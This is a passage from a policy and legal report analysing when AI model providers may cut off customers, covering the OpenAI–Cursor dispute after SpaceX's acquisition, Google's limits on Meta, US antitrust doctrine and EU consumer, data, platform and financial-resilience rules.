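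Musk responded that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, who co-founded Cursor and now works for SpaceX, was more conciliatory. He said that the companies were talking and that Cursor had for years treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. That was a reasonable view after nearly four years of working together, but Cursor had signed a contract that let OpenAI reconsider if Cursor changed hands.

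SpaceX could have absorbed the loss of OpenAI's models fairly easily. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that every Cursor plan already included Grok 4.5, which Cursor had released jointly with Musk's AI business in July. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers who preferred OpenAI's models would have had more trouble. They could have kept using them in the editor with their own API keys, but they would have paid OpenAI's standard prices.

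Nobody lost access to the existing models. When the 12 November deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much of the settlement concerned safeguards and how much concerned money.

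### Google's limits on Meta

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Google had limited its rival Meta's use of Gemini, without ending it, because Google lacked computing capacity. The shortfall disrupted some of Meta's internal AI projects, and several other Google customers also faced limits, according to Reuters' account of the report, *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). IANS's *Google restricts Meta's access to Gemini AI capacity amid computing constraints* (2026) adds that the restrictions began around March and that Meta urged its employees to use AI more sparingly.

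Meta competes with Google in advertising and in AI, and it reportedly suffered more than the other customers. But it was also among the largest buyers, so it could have lost the most even if Google treated every customer alike. Suppose Meta asks for 40 units of capacity and nine other customers ask for 5 each, but Google has only 68 units instead of the 85 they want. If Google gives everyone 80% of their request, Meta loses 8 units and each of the others loses 1. If Google instead fills the nine smaller orders completely and gives Meta the remaining 23 units, Meta bears the whole shortage. Google might still have a good reason, such as protecting hospitals, but it would need to justify the choice. The public reports don't give the share of its request that each customer received.

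### Safety, rivalry or both

A provider can have a good safety reason and a selfish commercial reason for the same decision. If SpaceX trained Grok on Astra's answers, Grok might pick up some of Astra's hacking skills without OpenAI's safeguards, and SpaceX would have a better product to sell against OpenAI's. Cutting off Cursor would reduce both risks, and an OpenAI executive could sincerely want to reduce both.

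The most useful evidence is how the provider treats other customers in a similar position. Anthropic let GitHub Copilot offer Claude 4 at launch even though Copilot's owner, Microsoft, was a major investor in OpenAI and developed AI models too. So Anthropic wasn't refusing every competitor, and it seems to have objected to OpenAI in particular. A test of OpenAI's reasons would be how it treats a customer whose owner has broken OpenAI's terms but does not compete with it. If OpenAI kept serving that customer without extra conditions, its stated concern about Cursor would look weaker, but no such customer is publicly known. Anthropic offered Cursor more computing power, which shows that it thought the risk of distillation was worth taking. But Shah and Kalia note that Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX, which gave it a commercial reason to be generous.

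OpenAI's plan let Cursor's users connect through their own API keys. Each user would then have had an account that OpenAI could monitor and close, which fits its concern about enforcing its terms. But if its main worry was distillation, the plan was incomplete, because the answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX controlled, and SpaceX might still have been able to collect them.

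Timing is strong evidence of a competitive motive in Windsurf's case, because its access changed when its expected owner did. It is much weaker evidence in Cursor's case, because the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after the sale. OpenAI would have had to act in the same weeks whether it feared misuse or competition.

The length of notice shows how urgent the provider thought the problem was. OpenAI was willing to leave its older models in Cursor for eleven weeks, so it can't have considered SpaceX's access to them an emergency. It withheld Astra immediately, which is consistent with a specific concern about that model. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days without claiming an emergency. Even if Anthropic was entitled to stop supplying a future part of OpenAI, a month's notice would have done it little harm and spared Windsurf's users much of the disruption.

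The December agreement is harder to interpret. If better protections made SpaceX an acceptable customer, OpenAI could have addressed its concern through a contract instead of ending supply. But SpaceX may only have accepted those protections because OpenAI had threatened to leave.

Anthropic's main reason was openly commercial. OpenAI had a credible concern about compliance, given Musk's admission, and an obvious interest in weakening a competitor. A court could learn more about their motives by ordering the companies to hand over internal emails, especially those executives wrote before anyone drafted a public explanation.

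### The American rules

US companies can normally choose their customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1919. The main exception comes from section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolising a market. A company may hold a monopoly that it won with a better product, but it may not use certain tactics to keep or extend that monopoly. Courts have occasionally treated a refusal to supply a rival as one of those tactics.

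The essential facilities doctrine grew out of *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railways had gained control of both railway bridges at St. Louis and the main ferry service for trains, so other railways could not get through the city without the group's permission. The Supreme Court ordered the group to admit its competitors on reasonable terms. The case involved an agreement among several companies, which the law treats more strictly than a decision by one company.

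*Otter Tail* (1973) concerned a single company, Otter Tail Power, which sold electricity to households in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns wanted to run their own supply, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other sellers over its lines. The Supreme Court held that the company had illegally used its control of the lines to keep its local monopolies.

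The usual statement of the test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to connect them to people's homes. A federal appeals court in Chicago held that AT&T had to provide those connections, and listed four things that a plaintiff must prove:

- a monopolist controls the facility
- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it
- the monopolist denies the competitor the use of it
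- the monopolist could feasibly provide it

In another line of cases, courts focus on the monopolist's conduct. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and a smaller rival, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to Highlands even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had dropped a popular and apparently profitable product without a convincing business reason, and had been willing to lose sales to hurt its rival.

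The Court became far more sceptical in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Rival telephone companies depended on parts of Verizon's network, and a law firm that used one of them complained that Verizon was deliberately filling rivals' orders badly. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 covers. It reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, that judges are poor at setting prices and terms, and that making competitors deal with each other could help them collude. The Court said it had never endorsed the essential facilities doctrine, but it did not reject the doctrine either. Verizon had never chosen to sell rivals this access to its network, and a regulator could already order it to share.

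Later cases about software have mostly favoured the company that withdrew access. Microsoft let the makers of the WordPerfect word processor use some programming interfaces in a test version of Windows 95, then withdrew them. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion before he joined the Supreme Court, required evidence that Microsoft had given up short-term profits for an anticompetitive purpose, and found none.

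A 2021 ruling on Facebook's API is even closer to the AI cases. Judge James Boasberg held that a general policy of denying rivals access to the API was lawful, even if Facebook was a monopolist. He thought that cutting off particular rivals that already had access might be illegal. But Facebook had last done that in 2013, and the government sued too late for him to order a remedy.

### How Windsurf and Cursor would fare

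| What a plaintiff would need | Windsurf | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| No reasonable way to duplicate the model | Weak, because it could buy other models | Very weak, because its owner makes one |
| Denial of access | Fairly strong for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Weak, because the cut-off never happened |
| Feasible to supply | Strong, unless chips were truly short | Strong |
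| Earlier profitable dealing | Strong for older models | Strong for older models, none for Astra |

Proving monopoly would be the biggest obstacle for both companies. Judge Learned Hand's 1945 rule of thumb was that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% is doubtful and 33% is certainly not enough. Anthropic had about 32% of business usage when it cut off Windsurf. Investors' surveys differ on OpenAI's share in 2026, but the highest estimate was 56%.

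A plaintiff could try to define a narrower market. Courts often consider whether a single seller of a product could profitably raise its price by about 5%. If so many toolmakers would switch from Claude to Gemini that the increase would be unprofitable, the two models belong in the same market. Windsurf might have argued that programmers insisted on Claude and would leave a tool that didn't offer it, as some of its users did. But Anthropic's lawyers would have quoted Windsurf's own description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a strong alternative. The same statement assured customers that the "magic of Windsurf has never been limited to the model", which would have weakened any claim that Claude was an essential input. Musk's indifference would have been just as unhelpful to a claim by SpaceX.

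Both companies would also struggle to prove that they couldn't duplicate the facility. Windsurf couldn't realistically have trained its own equivalent of Claude, but courts also consider whether a plaintiff can buy a reasonable substitute. Windsurf could buy Gemini immediately, and even some Claude capacity from other hosts. Cursor's owner was already building a leading model. A small start-up that had fine-tuned a hosted model and couldn't move it elsewhere would have a better argument, although even that might show only that switching is expensive.

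The claims would be strongest on feasibility. A telephone company may need to build special equipment to connect a rival, but an AI provider already has an API, a price list and standard terms. A judge who ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Windsurf could have used the price that Anthropic charged everyone else. This weakens the Supreme Court's objection in *Trinko* that judges would have to invent the terms, but doesn't entirely remove it. When chips are scarce, a judge would still have to decide how much capacity a rival gets and whose requests must wait.

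Both customers could point to a history of voluntary and presumably profitable dealing, as Highlands did in *Aspen*. Windsurf offered to keep paying, much as Highlands tried to buy lift tickets at the retail price. But a provider with too few chips may lose nothing by refusing a customer. If Anthropic could sell the same hour of computing to Cursor for the same price, it sacrificed no profit by dropping Windsurf, and *Aspen* and Gorsuch's opinion both treat such a sacrifice as important evidence. Anthropic also kept selling Claude to Windsurf users who brought their own keys, and OpenAI planned to do the same for Cursor's users, whereas the ski company refused to sell Highlands even those retail tickets.

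OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic did when it planned to drop Cursor, one of the largest buyers of other companies' models. But the contract expressly allowed OpenAI to leave after a change of ownership, and a judge would be reluctant to call it predatory to use a right Cursor had agreed to. OpenAI could also cite Musk's admission as a legitimate business reason. SpaceX would then have to show that the reason was a pretext or that the harm to competition outweighed it.

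Because earlier dealing carries so much weight, a provider that has never sold its best model to rivals is safer in court than one that sold it to them for years and then stopped. OpenAI's refusal to give Cursor access to Astra would therefore have been easier to defend than withdrawing GPT models that Cursor already had. If courts enforced the rule strictly against AI companies, some might keep new models for their own products from the start, which would leave outside developers worse off.

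### The European rules

EU law is more favourable to customers. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. Dominance generally requires a smaller market share than monopoly does under US law. EU courts presume dominance above 50%, and the European Commission, which enforces the law, considers it unlikely below 40%. Anthropic was probably not dominant when it cut off Windsurf. By 2026 one investor's survey put Anthropic above 50% and another put OpenAI above 50%, so a plaintiff in Europe could at least argue that either company was dominant.

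The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has long been wary of dominant suppliers that cut off existing customers. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a company stopped selling an Italian manufacturer the raw material for a tuberculosis drug after deciding to sell the drug itself. The Court called this an abuse. Similarly, an AI provider may sell a model to toolmakers and then release its own tool.

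A rival that has never had access faces a much stricter test under *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network, the only nationwide one. The Court said he would need to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him in the newspaper market, that the larger publisher had no objective justification for it, and that the network was indispensable. To prove that it was indispensable, he had to show that a second network would not be viable even for a newspaper as large as his rival's, not just for one as small as his own. Bronner could also sell papers through shops, kiosks and the post, so he would have failed.

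An AI toolmaker would almost certainly fail the *Bronner* test too, because several companies already make competing models. But in February 2025 the Court limited the test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million.

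The Court held that a rival needn't prove that access is indispensable if the dominant company developed its platform for third parties to use. Refusing access can be an abuse even if it only makes the rival's app less attractive. Google could refuse if Enel X's app would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or if making it work was technically impossible. Otherwise, Google had to produce the necessary software within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee. It could not refuse merely because it had no ready-made template for electric-car charging apps.

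A model API fits this exception well, since a provider creates it so that outside developers can build on its model. A toolmaker could argue that, under Android Auto, it need not show that Claude or GPT is indispensable. The provider would reply that it sells a product and has not opened a platform, or that it designed the API for customers other than direct competitors. No court has yet decided between these arguments. The toolmaker would still have to prove that the provider is dominant and that the cutoff harmed competition beyond the toolmaker's own lost sales.

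The ruling's security exception also leaves a dominant provider room to act against misuse. If OpenAI had good evidence that SpaceX would use Astra's answers to build a model without safeguards, it could offer that as a justification. The justification would be weaker if a technical restriction could have prevented the danger without disconnecting Cursor's users. The December agreement suggests that OpenAI found such restrictions, though only after months of work by both companies.

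### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

European regulators have ordered Meta to restore its AI rivals' access to WhatsApp, but WhatsApp is a messaging app, not an essential AI model. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's rules for businesses so that, from January 2026, companies whose main product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it there, while Meta's own assistant remained. Other businesses could still use AI to answer their customers, so an airline could keep its booking chatbot, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT.

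Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it ordered the company to suspend the new terms while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. Meta then offered to readmit competitors for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

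On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms. Meta had five working days to let the chatbots back in for free, as The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. It was the Commission's first such emergency antitrust order since 2019.

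Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free while European businesses paid for it. The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI can afford a reasonable fee. But a fee high enough to drive assistants off WhatsApp would have had the same effect as a ban and been hard on smaller AI companies.

In its full decision, published later, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that the strain on Meta's systems justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument about strain resembles Anthropic's about scarce chips. A regulator can test such claims by comparing who uses the capacity with who loses access.

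The WhatsApp order would be of limited help to Windsurf or Cursor. People use WhatsApp because their friends and family do, and one person can't move a family group to another app alone. This makes Meta's position much more durable than a model provider's, because a toolmaker can add a second model without persuading anyone else to switch. The order does show that the Commission will act before it has decided whether a company broke the law, if it thinks rivals might otherwise disappear.

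### When the leader keeps changing

Ramzanali and Rajan warn of serial monopolies, which could harm competition even though no provider stays ahead for long. Suppose the best coding model comes from a different company every six months, and each leader refuses to supply its model to rivals' tools. A start-up might lose its users during the first six months and never benefit from the next leader's model.

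Courts usually look for monopoly power that is likely to last, and a lead of a few months would rarely qualify. Delay also hurts plaintiffs, because the market can change before a court rules. In November 2025 Boasberg ruled against the government in the rest of its case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. He held that the government had to prove Meta had a monopoly at that time, regardless of its position years earlier, and had failed to do so in a market that TikTok and YouTube had changed. A plaintiff seeking damages can rely on the market as it was when the harm occurred, but damages paid years later won't bring back a start-up's users.

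Emergency orders only partly solve the problem of delay. Ribera argued that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", as The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reported. The Commission took about six months from opening its WhatsApp investigation to issuing the order, whereas Windsurf was back on Claude in about six weeks. An American judge can act faster by granting a preliminary injunction, but the plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, which is difficult with a weak monopoly claim.

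Short monopolies therefore strengthen the argument for new rules more than they strengthen a claim under existing antitrust law. An equal-treatment statute like the neutrality proposals would apply even without a monopoly, so a toolmaker could complain during the few months that matter. If the providers had agreed to cut off Cursor, existing law's stricter rules on joint boycotts would have applied even if none of them had a monopoly.

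### Users who are not rivals

Antitrust law protects competition, so it gives little help to most people who lose access to a model. A family whose ChatGPT account OpenAI closes by mistake doesn't compete with OpenAI. Neither does a novelist who misses GPT-4o, and a clinic that uses Claude to sort messages doesn't compete with Anthropic. Losing access may hurt them more than it would hurt a software company with a backup, but it doesn't make the market less competitive.

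Researchers are in a similar position. If a provider banned a university team because its tests embarrassed the provider, the team could complain of retaliation, but it would have trouble identifying a market in which the ban reduced competition. A company that sells safety tests might have a better claim if the provider sold competing tests and cut it off for that reason.

The developers who used Cursor had little protection either. They depended on a contract between OpenAI and Cursor that they had never seen, and as The Next Web noted, Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider cuts off. A successful claim by SpaceX would have helped these developers, but SpaceX could settle on whatever terms suited it. They were not represented in the November negotiations, although OpenAI had acknowledged that its decision affected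 them most.

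## What do existing contract, cloud and platform rules require?

Users who get little help from antitrust law may get more from other rules, at least in Europe. EU law can entitle some banned users to an explanation of the ban and some subscribers to a refund, and it requires banks to plan for losing a supplier. Legislators wrote most of these rules for shops, social networks and cloud storage, so it is often unclear whether they cover an AI model. Hardly any of the rules require a provider to keep serving a customer it wants to drop.

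### Consumer contracts

The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 covers standard terms that a consumer can only accept or refuse, such as those for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, and the consumer is not bound by it. The Directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company:

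- end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds
- end the contract and keep money for services it hasn't supplied
- change the service without a valid reason

Evidence that a subscriber is running a fraud would surely count as serious grounds. A provider would find it harder to justify permanently banning a novelist because its software mistook a poisoning scene for a real plan. A court might accept suspicion alone as grounds for a brief suspension but not for a termination. Few people would go to court over a $20 subscription, but EU law also lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many users, which is more realistic.

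The Digital Content Directive, which EU countries have applied since 2022, limits how providers can change a digital service. It applies to paid subscriptions, and to many free ones if the provider makes further use of the consumer's personal data. A provider may change a service beyond routine maintenance only if the contract gives a valid reason, and it can't charge extra for the change. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must warn the consumer reasonably in advance. The consumer can then cancel within 30 days and get back any money paid for the remaining period.

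A novelist in Dublin could have argued that losing GPT-4o was such a change, and OpenAI could have replied that ChatGPT still worked. Even if she had won, she would have gained only the right to cancel and to retrieve what she had written, and OpenAI could still have retired the model. The Directive also does not cover a provider's decision to end a contract, which is left to national law.

More consumer rules may follow. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reported a proposal in November to give consumers the same level of protection online as offline, but the proposal is not yet law.

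### Business contracts

Businesses get less legal protection than consumers because they are expected to look after themselves. The rules also differ by country. German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard terms between companies, while courts elsewhere are more likely to enforce what the parties signed.

France has one of the few rules aimed at suppliers that stop serving a customer. A company that abruptly ends an established commercial relationship, even partly, can owe damages if its written notice was too short for the length of the relationship. It cannot be liable for short notice if it gave 18 months, and it can end the relationship without notice if the other side seriously broke the contract. A French software firm that had bought access to Claude for three years could therefore claim that thirty days' notice was too short. But it would be seeking damages after it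 had lost access, and the provider would probably argue that the contract's choice of foreign law excluded the French rule.

### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, is meant to stop cloud companies from trapping their customers. Its switching rules protect both businesses and consumers, including people on free plans, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*. A switch works like this:

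1. The customer says it wants to leave. The provider can require at most two months' notice.
2. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider helps with the move and keeps the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend this to as much as seven months.
3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

These rights override the contract, even one signed before the Act applied, as DLA Piper (2025) explained. Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge for their costs in handling a switch. After that, they can't charge for switching at all, though they can still impose a proportionate penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early, according to Deloitte Legal's *Cloud switching EU Data Act*.

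The rules cover "data processing services", which Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) describes as on-demand access to scalable computing resources, including some software sold as a service. A model API arguably fits this description, since customers can greatly increase their use without going through a salesperson. A provider could object that its customers buy model outputs and have no control over the computers. The Next Web noted that nobody has ruled on this.

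Even if the Act covers model APIs, the customer would still bear most of the cost of switching. It can export its prompts, stored answers and fine-tuning examples for free, but this saves little because they amount to only a few gigabytes of text. It probably can't take the fine-tuned model, because the provider can withhold data that would reveal its trade secrets. The customer would also have to pay for the weeks of testing that a new model requires.

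The bigger problem is that only the customer can start a switch. If the provider ends the contract, the Act sets no minimum notice. The customer could still ask to switch, but might not have time to finish. Suppose a toolmaker in Berlin got the same notice as Cursor, from 29 August to 12 November, and asked to switch on the first day. If its provider required two months' notice of the switch, the 30-day transition would run from 29 October to 28 November, ending 16 days after the cut-off. If the provider had given only 30 days' notice of the cut-off, the contract would end before the transition began. The Act doesn't make clear whether a request to switch would extend the contract. It would be strange if it did, because a fraudster could then postpone a ban by making one.

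A less familiar part of the Data Act covers suppliers that end a contract. It presumes a term unfair if one business imposed it on another and it allows termination at unreasonably short notice. A court judges the notice by considering whether the customer can switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose, two factors that resemble T and L in the earlier formula. The supplier can still terminate quickly if it has serious grounds. The rule would suit an API customer that has been cut off, but it applies to terms about access to data and its use, and a provider would argue that a clause ending access to a model isn't such a term. The rule covers contracts signed since September 2025 and will extend to some older ones on 12 September 2027, a date listed in Bird & Bird's *EU Data Act* (2025).

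### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to giving a banned user an explanation. It applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and its protection extends to companies as well as individuals. If a host suspends or closes an account because of something the user provided, it has to tell the user:

- the facts it relied on
- the law or the contract term it applied
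- whether it used automated tools
- how to challenge the decision

The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which probably lets the host keep its detection methods secret. The host can send it at the moment of the ban, so the user may get no time to prepare.

Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, have further duties. Unless they are small companies, they must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and they can't rely on software alone to decide those complaints. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision isn't binding.

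A chatbot fits these categories only in part. It stores users' files and conversations, which looks like hosting, and some chatbots let people publish a conversation, which looks like running a platform. Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and its first DSA report, for May to December 2025, counts only moderation connected with those aspects. Web search is probably one of them, since the company's overview describes blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. The overview also mentions action against accounts. The report is about Claude.ai. A developer who uses the API would have a weaker claim under the Act, since the API mainly processes a request and returns an answer.

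Whether the DSA entitles a banned customer to an explanation also depends on the reason for the ban. If Anthropic banned a European farm company because of its employees' questions about fertiliser, the ban would concern information they had provided, and an explanation might be due. If it banned the company for sharing an account or having a Chinese owner, an explanation might not be due, because the reason would have nothing to do with what anyone typed or uploaded. Bulk spammers aren't owed an explanation either.

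The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may also entitle individuals to human review. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied this to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff meaningfully reviewed the decisions. A freelance programmer who earns her living with Claude Code could make a similar argument, but someone who uses Claude for recipes probably couldn't.

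### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 also requires a provider to give notice before it drops a business. It protects companies that sell to consumers through an online marketplace or app store. A platform that wants to end its whole service to a seller must give reasons at least 30 days in advance. The 30 days don't apply if the law requires faster action or if the seller has repeatedly broken the rules. If the platform only suspends the seller, it must give reasons by the time the suspension starts. Larger platforms also need a free complaints system.

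Most API customers would gain nothing from the Regulation. A firm that builds a tutoring app on GPT sells it through its own website, so OpenAI is its supplier rather than its marketplace. The Regulation could protect a shop that sells to consumers inside a chatbot, or a developer whose app appears in the chatbot's app store. It might then entitle a firm to 30 days' notice before removal from the store, but not before losing access to the model its product uses.

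Even this protection may not last, because the European Commission has proposed repealing the Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). A paper in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen objected that small firms would lose the 30 days' notice and asked for permanent protection. Another problem is that the Digital Markets Act relies on the Regulation's definitions, as Göhsl (2026) notes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*.

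By June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, was working on a draft that would repeal only some of the provisions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October, and Parliament expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Regulation therefore remained in force in early December. The package would also exempt some small businesses from parts of the Data Act's switching rules, but companies as big as OpenAI and Google wouldn't qualify.

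### Banks and their suppliers

Financial regulation does the most to prepare for a provider leaving, but it places most of the work on the customer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its definition of technology suppliers covers cloud, software and data analytics companies, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A company selling a model API almost certainly counts too.

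A bank's contract with such a supplier must state how much notice each side has to give and how the bank will get its data back. If the service supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the contract must also require the supplier to keep providing it for an adequate transition period while the bank moves to a replacement. The bank needs its own tested exit plan as well. DORA doesn't fix the length of the transition, but a provider that refuses to offer one can't properly sell to a bank for critical or important functions. This is similar to the US General Services Administration's deal with OpenAI, except that under DORA even a small bank gets its bargaining power from the law.

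A bank or insurer may not know which AI models it depends on. For example, an insurer might buy a claims assistant from a software company that runs it on Claude, then lose the assistant because of a dispute between two other companies. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank has urged financial firms to map their dependence on AI suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions.

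DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. They named the first 19 in November 2025, after considering how much damage a supplier's failure would do and how hard the supplier would be to replace. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials said at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they set no date. Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, said that AI companies had shown an interest in joining.

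An AI company might welcome designation because supervision reassures banks. Supervisors would inspect the supplier's systems and recommend improvements, but designation would not give them the power to order OpenAI to keep serving a particular customer. If a supplier ignores serious risks, the supervisors' last resort is to make banks stop using it, and the banks would then lose access just as they would if the supplier had terminated their service.

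The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", but its rules on ending services go further. A designated supplier must prepare for the orderly end of its critical services, whatever the cause, and for returning its customers' data. The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Again, no specialist AI developer is on the list. Oversight covers only particular services, so Google Cloud's designation doesn't necessarily extend to Gemini.

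British regulators have reason to look at AI suppliers next. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside companies' AI in 53% of financial firms' high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to the business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Until an AI company is designated a critical third party, a bank has to rely on its own plans for a disruption, and it would still need those plans after designation. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) advises firms to keep checking their exit arrangements and testing how they would respond to a disruption.

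### What American law offers

The United States has no general equivalent of these rules. State contract law usually enforces a term that lets a provider end the contract, unless a court finds the term unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, requires reasonable notice before a party ends an open-ended contract, but that section covers sales of goods, so an API customer could only ask a court to apply the principle by analogy.

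A provider may have to keep its promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its powers can protect small firms as well as consumers. It could in principle call OpenAI's shortened notice to GPT-4o's API users deceptive if those users had reasonably relied on the longer notice period in the company's policy. But strictly enforcing such promises would probably lead providers to promise less.

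Like the Data Act, US law gives more protection to customers who want to leave a provider than to customers the provider drops. A 2010 federal law requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to offer a simple way to cancel, but it doesn't require them to warn subscribers before closing their accounts. Courts have also relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits over users' content, to reject claims by people banned from social networks. They haven't settled how far it protects AI providers.

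Florida's 2021 law on social networks requires a large platform that bans someone for more than 14 days to let them retrieve their data for at least 60 days. The law defines a social media platform as a service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, which is broad enough that ChatGPT might qualify. In 2022, two years before the *Moody* ruling, the federal appeals court in Atlanta blocked much of the law but left the data rule in place. Nobody seems to have applied the rule to a chatbot, and only the state can enforce it. Texas's law requires a network to give reasons and allow an appeal when it removes a user's post, but it covers only services where people mainly post to one another.

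In 2023, US federal regulators issued joint guidance telling banks to plan for the end of important supplier contracts, including the cost and time of moving elsewhere. Because it is guidance, it doesn't guarantee a transition period, whereas DORA's contract rules do.

### Where the gaps are

A small European software firm on a standard API contract may fall outside almost all of these rules. It isn't a consumer or a bank, its product isn't sold inside a chatbot, and the DSA probably doesn't cover its API account. If its provider suspends it overnight, its strongest claim may be under its country's contract law. If a government orders the cut-off, even well-protected customers such as banks are exposed, because a contract can't make a provider do something illegal. In the table, "none" means the rule gives no specific protection against that cut-off.

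| Rule and whom it protects | Ban for suspected misuse | Contract ended for commercial reasons | Model retired | Model withdrawn by government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Terms Directive: EU consumers | Reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds | Reasonable notice; refund of unused money | Provider needs a valid reason | Order is probably a valid reason |
| Digital Content Directive: EU consumers | None | None | Warning and right to cancel, if the service gets worse | Possible price cut or right to cancel |
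| Data Act switching rules: EU cloud customers, perhaps including API users | None | No minimum notice; customer can try to start a switch | None | None |
| Digital Services Act: users of hosting services, including parts of some chatbots | Reasons, if the ban concerns the user's content; complaint rights on platforms | None | None | None |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation: firms selling to EU consumers through a platform | Reasons; 30 days before termination, except for repeated breaches | Reasons and 30 days' notice | None | No 30-day notice if the law requires faster action |
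| DORA: EU financial firms | Exit plan; transition depends on the contract | Agreed notice, plus a transition for critical functions | Exit plan; transition depends on the contract | Exit plan only |
| UK critical third parties regime: financial firms using a designated supplier | Supplier must plan for an orderly end | Supplier must plan for an orderly end | Supplier must plan for an orderly end, if the model is a critical service | Plans may help, but can't override the order |
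| US federal and state law: customers generally | Contract terms; perhaps 60 days' access to data in Florida | Contract terms, unless unconscionable | Provider's own promises | No right to continued service |

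## What duties to continue service, and what exceptions, would fit AI models?

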